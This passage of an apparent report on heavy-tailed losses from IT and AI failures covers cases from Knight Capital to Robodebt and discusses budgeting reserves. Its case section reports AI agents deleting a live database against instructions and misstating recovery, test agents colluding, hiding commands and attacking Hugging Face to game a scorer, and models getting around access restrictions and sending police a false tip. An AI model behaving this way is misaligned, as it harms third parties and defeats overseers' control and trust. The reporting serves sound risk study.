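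In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight first put its loss at $440 million, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later put it at more than $460 million. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to survive.

Knight's loss fell mainly on one company, but the July 2024 failure at CrowdStrike, a security company, affected thousands because they all ran the same program. CrowdStrike's software works deep inside Windows, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. On 19 July the company sent its customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The rules called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

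CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and some companies took days to recover.

Estimates of the loss differ widely. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Henderson and colleagues use a figure of $1.7 billion from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which is less than a third as large even though it is meant to cover the whole economic loss. This disagreement would matter far more for an estimate of the total than for an estimate of the exponent, because the formula for the exponent uses logarithms. In a tail of 24 events with an exponent of 1, tripling one loss lowers the exponent only to about 0.96.

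Cirillo and Taleb's upper limit works for Knight, whose owners could lose no more than the company's value, but not for CrowdStrike, where most of the damage fell on customers. Their combined losses could have exceeded CrowdStrike's value. The size of the largest deployment failures may therefore depend less on how big the responsible organisation is than on how many others use its software.

### The outages of November 2026

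When many systems fail within a few days, people tend to look for one cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes seven organisations that had trouble between 11 and 17 November 2026.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
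| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped across the US for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service interrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in problems | A technical issue |
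| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network went offline | Maintenance |

Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, called the week the worst for outages in 13 years, and headlines such as Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026) linked the failures to AI. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its failure. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

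Grantham-Philips and colleagues do describe an indirect connection with AI. AI tools helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards, and that this happened at the NSA. Hurried patching could cause failures in many organisations at once without any attack, but Clayton's explanation covers only one of the seven.

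How well coincidence explains the rest depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently at an average rate of one a week, a week with seven or more should occur about once in 230 years. At two a week it should occur about every four years, and at three a week more than once a year. Nobody had defined beforehand what would count as a major outage, so the true rate is unknown. Publicity also affects the count, since Marriott's sign-in problems would probably have attracted little attention in an ordinary week.

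### What AI incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if AI contributed to actual harm, and has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have caused harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which compares the two, warns researchers to check how each database is built before counting its entries.

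Even the number of incidents depends partly on judgement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined these two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and used an AI model to remove duplicates and events without harm, which left 1,901 incidents. If it was unclear whether two records described the same event, the model kept both, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident. This rule is sensible for finding cases but tends to inflate the count.

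Researchers cannot estimate a loss distribution from counts like these, because most of the records come from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and journalists rarely know the amount lost. Journalists are also more likely to report large harms than small ones. If losses from AI incidents had a tail exponent of 1.3, and the chance of press coverage rose in proportion to the square root of the loss, the reported losses would have an exponent of 0.8, and a researcher would wrongly infer an infinite mean. The reports could instead understate large losses if companies kept their most expensive failures quiet.

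Some researchers have tried to grade severity instead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) measures how far harm is concentrated in a few incidents. It uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each of 1,498 incidents has 30 ratings. *AI Harmonics* (2025) counts how often each type of harm receives each severity rating.

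These ratings rank incidents but do not measure how much worse one is than another, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Like the UK government's red ratings, the top score also covers losses of very different sizes, so measures of concentration based on such scores will tend to understate the share of damage from the worst cases.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) ran into a similar difficulty with incidents involving self-driving vehicles. 96% were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated "substantial". The ratings also seemed to reflect an incident's regulatory or social importance more than physical injury. The study recommends established injury scales, which would help with crashes but not with financial losses. None of these projects fits a tail to losses from AI systems.

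### What mandatory reporting will add

Two state laws require AI developers to report some incidents, whether or not the press covers them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

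These reports should reveal some events that companies would otherwise keep private, including cases where a model deceived its developer to get around safety controls but harmed nobody. Because the laws define who must report, researchers will also be able to relate the number of incidents to a known group of companies, which they cannot do with press reports.

The laws will add much less to the study of ordinary deployment failures. They apply to the companies that develop advanced models, not to every bank or insurer that uses one. California's definition of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. An insurer whose AI system wrongly rejected $60 million of valid claims would not have to report the error, and a loss the size of Knight's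 would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

The public will also see little detail, because California plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Developers must describe what happened but need not state how much money anyone lost, and they would seldom know by the reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days. Insurance claims and court records come later and include amounts, so they are more likely to show how heavy the tail is.

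## Case reports of automated and AI systems that failed in use

Loss records give the size of a loss but rarely the reason nobody stopped it sooner, which inquiries, court cases and organisations' own reports on single failures often explain. The cases below differ in how many people they harmed, how fast the harm grew, whether anyone could undo it and how long it went unnoticed.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

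Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan were conventional software that applied fixed rules to government records. They were not modern AI models, but they are among the best-documented cases of software making decisions about large numbers of people with little or no human review.

The Australian government started Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for the whole year. If a person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned this amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits, particularly students, do not have stable earnings all year.

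A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim a benefit for the other half. The student was entitled to every payment, but the software would average the income over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit and demand A$5,200.

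The Australian Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, without a breakdown. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging their income could not prove that they did.

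The average debt was about A$4,000, an amount that one caseworker could easily get wrong on one file. If 1,000 caseworkers had each handled 433 of these cases, and each had a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rules, about ten would have done so and raised about A$17 million in false debts between them. If one program handles every case and has the same 1% chance of containing the mistake, the average loss is the same, but there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing A$1.73 billion. A wrong assumption shared by all the components of an IT project concentrates risk in the same way.

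A supervisor might also have noticed if ten caseworkers were finding far larger debts than their colleagues, but when one program makes the same mistake in every case, there are no other results to compare. The people accused could object, but many would have needed payslips several years old. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

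People noticed the fault long before the government stopped using the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that government lawyers had questioned the legality of averaging before the scheme began. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions also rejected averaging. Each decision removed only one person's debt, and the government kept applying the rule to everyone else.

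The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Refunds cannot undo the emotional and psychological harm that the Senate committee called devastating.

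The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records and could treat them as fraud without a person checking. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused of fraud* reports that MiDAS also imposed large penalties automatically. Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, so a claimant falsely accused over $2,000 could be told to repay it with an $8,000 penalty, for a total of $10,000 before interest.

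The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, applies only to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The article also reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. If these came from the group with the 93% error rate, the state had checked about 22,000 findings in that group.

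The state was still reviewing the other 28,000 or so findings in 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If this share held for the rest, about 34,000 of the 50,000 findings were false. Staff had apparently played some part in many of these cases, which may have reduced the error rate, but almost half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

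The 93% error rate applies only to the software's accusations, and its error rate across all claims could have been much lower. If it had screened a million claims, 20,000 false accusations would have affected only 2% of them. Because real fraud was rare, a rule with a small error rate could still produce mostly false accusations.

The state stopped making fraud findings by computer alone around the end of August 2015, after 23 months and the first lawsuits. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022 and that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The computer accused about 40,000 people, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but only about 8,100 were listed as eligible for the settlement, an average of about $2,500 each before legal fees.

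Both governments had a financial reason to expect more debts. Robodebt was meant to recover money, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. False debts at first looked like recovered money, so a rise in debts that should have been a warning could seem like a success.

### Zillow's home-buying business

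Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell them. A model predicted what each home would sell for a few months later, and Zillow based its offer on that prediction. Managers chose how many homes to buy and could adjust the offers.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, two and a half times as many as in the previous quarter, and sold only 3,032. Price growth was slowing, and a shortage of workers delayed repairs. Zillow stopped making new offers in October and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it owned. The business lost $881 million in 2021.

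Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. This is plausible, and Zillow could lose money even if its forecasts were right on average. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5% around the true value, and owners accept only offers that are too high. Zillow would then overpay by an average of 4% on the homes it bought, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. In practice some owners accept less for a quick sale, which would reduce the overpayment. Jørgensen found the same selection effect in bidding for software projects, except that low bids win there.

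Management's use of the model explains more of the loss. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that the model's offers had been too low earlier in the year, and that managers had raised them and sped up purchases to catch up with a rival. Zillow's purchase numbers are consistent with this account. If Zillow had kept buying at the previous quarter's pace, it would have owned about 5,900 fewer homes, and the write-down would have been about $180 million smaller at the same loss per home.

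Zillow's rival Opendoor bought homes in a similar way and had no comparable write-down in that quarter, so a difficult market cannot explain all of Zillow's loss. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after house prices had begun to fall. Buying homes based on price forecasts was therefore risky even for a company that had avoided Zillow's mistakes in 2021. The errors in Zillow's model made some loss likely, and its managers made the loss much larger by buying so many homes so quickly.

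Zillow could not have found the errors immediately, because it learned whether an offer was too high only when it resold the home. A company that triples its purchases during such a delay commits money before it sees the results of its earlier decisions.

### AI agents with access to live systems

An AI agent can do damage within minutes if it has permission to change a live system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

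The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He found the deletion the same day and recovered the records. His instruction had failed because it was only text, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's public reply are good evidence that the deletion happened, but nobody published an independent investigation. News stories often repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

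The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved many more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Three researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

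Some of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Vaid had found in experiments that agents copy one another's cheating. In this case, agents also divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

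The attack grew out of attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently included no such check, so hundreds of agents attacked another company partly because of a false belief about the test.

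Most of the activity stopped on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why this happened, so the timing is not evidence that anyone had the agents under control. The investigators were also missing a small fraction of the activity, and agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The large volume of messages is strong evidence that the agents cooperated. Their motives are less certain, because the researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they say these tools are often unreliable. They do not estimate Hugging Face's losses.

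People misused one of Binance's own AI tools in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange on 29 October 2026. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total impact at about $6.3 billion and said that the attacker had probably used an engineer's laptop to reach a service that could submit withdrawals.

Binance published a fuller account on 3 November. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) reports that an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake job interview, and that the attackers then moved between developers' devices. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that the attackers tampered with a program that developers downloaded, and that Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets that hold customers'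 assets.

Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had access for months but made the withdrawals over nearly four hours. They withdrew an average of about $26 million a minute. Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure cost the company about $10 million a minute.

Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the theft to employees who let AI write their code. Makhana Mornings points out that Binance's account does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

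Segal's view fits the published facts best. The tool helped the attackers reach more devices, but they also needed the fake interview, the malicious software and a service that would approve billions of dollars in withdrawals. Without the tool, they might have found another route, or someone might have caught them while they looked for one. Binance's preliminary account isn't enough to tell which, and the company has its own reasons to present the attack as sophisticated.

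Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by 3 November. Even if it recovers all of this, about $3.5 billion will still be missing. EconoTimes reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. This protected customers by moving the loss to Binance, which had promised to cover it from its own money and an emergency fund.

An agent can also make a serious mistake that has almost no effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model used a form on a page about an unsolved murder to send the police a false tip.

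Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, whose sender claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

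The Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it to investigators. Their filter, which was independent of Anthropic's test, prevented the harm. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion long before Anthropic noticed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic also reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases, the models used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for opening web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal, but turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring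 catches such behaviour.

### Reach, speed, reversibility and detection

| Case | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Detection and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people, A$1.73 billion in debts | Over four years | Refunds for money, not for distress | Heavy criticism by late 2016, ended November 2019 |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 people accused by computer | 23 months | Partial compensation, years later | Lawsuits in 2015, ended that August |
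| Zillow | 9,790 homes, $304 million write-down | A few months | Homes resold, losses permanent | Within months, as resale prices came in |
| Replit | One customer's database | Probably seconds | Customer restored the data | Same day |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents attacking one company | Days | Unclear | Most runs ended on 12 July, cause unknown |
| Binance | About $6.34 billion | Nearly four hours of withdrawals | 45% frozen or intercepted | Intrusion missed for months, withdrawals stopped in hours |
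| False police tip | One form | One test run | Nothing to undo | About two months |

Slow detection did not always mean a large loss. Anthropic took about two months to find the false tip, which did almost no harm, whereas Binance lost control of billions in four hours. In an average hour, the thieves took more than all of Robodebt's demands combined. The time available to respond depends on how much damage a system can do per hour.

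Detecting a problem limits the harm only if someone then acts to stop it. Faster detection would have done little for Robodebt's victims after 2016, because the government already knew of the objections and continued for three more years. In the Binance theft, by contrast, finding the intruders at any point in the preceding months could have prevented the whole loss.

The way damage grows affects the tail as well. Suppose a failure causes the same loss every hour, and someone has the same chance of stopping it in each hour. Very large losses are then rare, because the probability falls exponentially with size, so the tail is thin. But if the loss starts at x₀ and grows by a constant percentage, the result is a power law:

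P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−h/g)

Here X is the final loss, h is the rate at which people stop failures, and g is the growth rate. Newman describes this combination of exponential growth and exponentially distributed stopping times as one general source of power laws.

If the loss doubles every day and failures last 35 hours on average, the tail exponent is about 1, where the mean loss becomes infinite. Halving the average duration to about 17 hours raises the exponent to 2. Stopping failures twice as fast therefore reduces the largest losses by much more than half if the damage spreads from one part of a system to the next.

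Robodebt probably resembled the steady case, since one debt did not create others. The Hugging Face attack may have been closer to the growing case, because agents recruited and helped one another, although OpenAI also launched more agents during those days. None of the cases provides enough data to estimate h or g.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Replit's agent deleted live data despite an instruction not to make changes, so an instruction alone does not reliably prevent such actions. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a system can fail this way, but estimating how often it happens would also require data on the cases that went well, as with the audited IT programmes.

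Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have had internet access, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four cases give a rate of one in 120 million.

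The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the wider search included a huge number of runs in which the models had little or no opportunity to reach an outside system. The four cases were not independent, because all occurred in tests by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration gave the models internet access that their instructions said they did not have. A company with a different set-up could have a much higher or lower rate.

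The fourth case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Even a developer with complete transcripts can therefore miss an incident for months, and a company with poorer records may never find it. According to The Decoder, METR asked after the Hugging Face attack for investigators to be able to search training data for similar events. Such searches would help show how often an AI model behaves this way in training, but not how often it causes losses for the businesses that use it.

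MiDAS comes closest to providing a rate, because the state reviewed thousands of its fraud findings, including those that nobody had challenged. But that is the rate of false accusations in one faulty system, so it does not show how many government systems have similar faults.

As in the AI incident databases, publicity affects which cases become known. Lemkin had a large audience and described his experiment as it happened, whereas a company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose 10,000 companies let agents change live data, and 20 deletions become public in a year. The yearly rate would be 0.2 deletions per 100 companies if every deletion became public, but 10 per 100 if only one in 50 did.

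## Setting budgets and reserves when a few projects dominate the cost

Case reports cannot tell a sponsor how often similar projects go wrong, but databases of finished projects can show how often they go over budget. Reference class forecasting uses these records to set the budget for a new project. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the outside view. Most teams take the inside view, building up an estimate from their own plan. Reference class forecasting has five steps:

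1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the planned one, before looking at their results.
2. Calculate each project's overrun ratio and sort the ratios from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable. If it is 20%, find the ratio that 80% of the projects stayed below (P80).
4. Multiply the new estimate by that ratio. The estimate should include about as much contingency as those in the class, or the budget will cover some risks twice.
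5. Change the result only if there is good evidence that the new project differs from the class.

British transport planners have for two decades used percentage additions to cost estimates that depend on the risk of overrun a sponsor accepts. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) advised sponsors of roads to add 15% if they accepted a 50% chance of an overrun, and 32% if they accepted only a 20% chance. For rail, the additions were 40% and 57%. For IT, the guide gave only a range of 10% to 200%, with "no probability distribution available", so sponsors could not match the addition to the risk they accepted.

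The last step needs restraint because almost every team can list reasons its project is safer than average, and many teams in the class probably had similar lists. *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, which is British transport guidance, keeps some general addition to the estimate even when planners have identified the risks well.

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) argues that the outside view is more accurate because past results include the effects of problems nobody foresaw. The argument is good, but the paper does not test it. Its main example is a textbook that Kahneman and several colleagues expected to write in about two years. One of them could not recall a similar book that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40% of such projects never finished. The group carried on and finished eight years later. One case is weak evidence, especially since people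 are more likely to retell the cases in which the outside view was right.

A proper test would set budgets for many new projects and count how many exceed them. With 100 projects, about 20 should exceed their P80 budgets, and a large error would be obvious. P99 budgets are much harder to check. If the true rate of exceeding them were 3% instead of 1%, a test of 100 projects would still find one or none about a fifth of the time.

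### Projects that seem to have no comparison

A team that believes its project is unique has no reason to look for a reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call the tendency to see projects as more singular than they are "uniqueness bias". They and their colleagues asked managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

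Among the 167 of these projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. The researchers also reported that the risk of an overrun of at least 76% rose from 1% at the lowest rating to 37% at the highest, although their published coefficients give about 30% rather than 37%. Perceived uniqueness had no significant relationship with delays or benefit shortfalls, for which they had less data.

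They then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more, and found similar projects in the same organisation or industry for all of them. Of the 23 with the highest ratings, 18 replaced complex old systems, a common kind of IT project. A manager in the Czech Republic gave the top rating to an installation of standard warehouse software that the manager's company already ran at nearly 1,000 other locations.

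It is less clear that believing a project is unique causes overruns. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so a large overrun may have made a project seem unusual. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out statistically. They doubt it is the whole explanation, partly because projects with higher ratings also had more unknowns in their designs and more changes in requirements. But these projects may have been harder than earlier ones of similar scope, and that difficulty would explain both the ratings and the overruns.

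Ratings collected before work starts would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the 59 precedents are a strong reason to look for a reference class even when a team says there is none. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest asking how the last ten projects that attempted the same thing turned out. Ten projects are enough to challenge an unrealistic estimate but far too few to estimate the tail.

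### The UK Treasury's figures for IT

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, requires officials to adjust for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's past forecasting errors, or on those of similar public bodies. If neither is available, they can use generic figures.

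For software and IT systems, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives additions of 10% to 200% for capital costs and 10% to 54% for duration. These figures come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald and predate nearly all of the projects in the 2022 Oxford data. They are still current, since HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations*, published in June 2026, refers officials to the same guidance.

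The 200% is the average past overrun, not the worst case. It is measured from the outline business case, which comes before the final decision to invest. Officials should start with this figure, so an IT project estimated at £10 million would enter the appraisal at £30 million. They can then reduce the addition as they deal with the causes of overruns, if someone independent verifies the evidence. If they had fully dealt with causes responsible for half of the expected overrun, the estimate would fall to £20 million.

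HM Treasury wants projects with effective risk management to reach the lower figure, 10%, by the time they award the main contract. This looks too low for a typical IT project. In the 2026 comparison of 23 project types, 41% of IT projects went over budget and 18% went over by more than half, so 10% would have been too small for somewhere between 18% and 41% of them.

### What a larger budget leaves uncovered

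The 2022 data, with 10.6% of projects above twice their estimates and a tail exponent of 1.3, allow a sponsor to choose a percentile. If q is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, the overrun ratio to plan for is

x = 2 · (0.106/q)^(1/1.3)

This formula works only when q is 10.6% or less, so it doesn't apply to P80, which has a 20% chance of being exceeded. That higher chance means P80 must be below 2, and the 2026 comparison suggests it is slightly below 1.5.

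The table applies these ratios to a project estimated at $10 million. The third column gives the average spending above each budget, counting projects that stay within it as zero. The last column uses the lower exponent of 0.92 from the 2026 comparison but keeps the same threshold and share of projects in the tail.

| Budget | Amount, exponent 1.3 | Average spending above it, exponent 1.3 | Amount, exponent 0.92 |
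|---|---|---|---|
| P80 | About $15 million | About $8 million | About $15 million |
| P90 | $21 million | $7 million | $21 million |
| P95 | $36 million | $6 million | $45 million |
| P99 | $123 million | $4 million | $260 million |

A P80 budget covers almost none of the tail. Raising the budget to P99 would add more than $100 million but only halve the average spending above it, because the few projects that still exceed it overspend hugely. With an exponent of 0.92, the average spending above any budget is infinite. HM Treasury also warns that P90 values often miss rare, extreme costs.

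The two exponents give nearly the same P90 budget, but their P99 budgets differ by more than a factor of two. A sponsor can therefore set a P80 or P90 budget without settling which exponent is right, but a reserve meant to cover the worst 1% depends on the exponent chosen.

An organisation with many projects should expect some of them to greatly exceed their estimates. With 20 independent projects, the chance that at least one costs more than twice its estimate is 1 − 0.894^20, or about 89%. The chance that at least one costs more than ten times its estimate is about 23%, or 39% with the lower exponent. If the projects share a supplier or a mistaken assumption, years with no large overrun and years with several both become more common.

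### Sharing a reserve between projects

An organisation can give each project a modest budget and hold one reserve for all of them. HM Treasury recommends a similar approach, in which officials calculate a contingency for each project but normally do not give it to the project, because the government insures itself. The organisation uses these contingency figures to decide how large a reserve it needs. Withholding the contingency also keeps project teams from treating it as money to spend.

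As with bank losses, how much a shared reserve saves depends on the tail exponent. Suppose two departments each run a project and agree to split both overruns equally. Each department now has two projects that could cause it a loss, but an overrun must be twice as large to cause the same loss as before. For very large losses, the chance of exceeding a given amount is therefore multiplied by

2 · 2^(−a) = 2^(1−a)

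This chance falls by about 19% if the exponent is 1.3 but rises by about 6% if it is 0.92. In the second case, both departments would be safer if each kept its own risk.

In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that if independent losses follow the same power law with an exponent of 1 or less, sharing them raises the chance of exceeding every possible level of loss, not only the extreme ones. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then refuse to share. A similar result holds for losses that follow a power law only in the tail, as IT overruns might, if the smaller losses meet a further condition.

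Under the rule for bank reserves, a shared reserve against very rare losses on 20 equal projects must be about 10 times the reserve for one project if the tail exponent is 1.3, and about 26 times if it is 0.92.

If an organisation always cancels projects at some multiple of their estimates, the mean loss is finite and pooling can work again. The proof supports this but implies that the cap has to be fairly low. With n equal projects, pooling still increases the risk that the average loss will exceed any given level up to the cap divided by n. For 20 projects capped at 100 times their estimates, this remains true up to an average cost of at least 5 times the estimate. A cap of 20 times lowers that point to the estimate itself, where nobody needs a reserve.

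Since the evidence for an exponent below 1 is weak, most organisations probably gain from a shared reserve, provided their projects do not all fail for the same reason. But the savings may be much smaller than those from pooling thin-tailed risks. An organisation could also pay an outside insurer to take on the risk. Chen, Embrechts and Wang find that both sides can gain from this, even when losses have an infinite mean, if the insurer is more willing to bear risk than the organisation.

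### Spending ceilings and staged funding

A spending ceiling limits the loss on each project. Suppose an organisation approves 20 projects with estimates of $10 million each and stops any that reaches $30 million. With a tail exponent of 1.3, about 6% of projects would reach the ceiling, so the organisation would cancel one or two of the 20. It would save about $125 million on average compared with finishing all of them.

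The organisation would also lose whatever the cancelled systems were worth, and it might still need to replace them. If a second attempt had the average overrun, it would cost about $18 million, so most of the saving would remain. But it may be no easier than the first, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs found with its health records.

A ceiling works only if the organisation enforces it while the loss is still bearable. According to *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), the London Stock Exchange spent 11 years on TAURUS, a project to replace paper share records. It cancelled the project without a working system after exceeding the initial budget by 13,200%, which was far too late to keep the loss bearable.

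Under a power law, a project's typical remaining cost grows in proportion to what the organisation has already spent. Of the projects that reach three times their estimate, half will end above 5.1 times, and of those that reach six times, half will end above 10.2 times. Managers often continue because they think an overrunning project must be nearly finished, but under this model a larger overrun makes a large remaining cost more likely. The model ignores any evidence of progress, so it should not outweigh independent tests showing that a system is almost ready.

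In principle, past spending should not affect the decision to continue a project. HM Treasury excludes sunk costs, which have already been incurred and cannot be recovered, from appraisals. If a project has spent $30 million and needs another $20 million to produce $15 million in benefits, the organisation should stop. If the benefits are $40 million, it should continue, even though the total cost of $50 million will exceed them. However, the $20 million estimate usually comes from the team whose earlier estimates were wrong. A spending ceiling agreed in advance does not depend on the team's latest forecast.

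Managers kept funding Quebec's CASA programme while it was failing, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment. Managers probably do this partly because stopping forces them to admit a loss immediately, while continuing lets them hope to avoid it.

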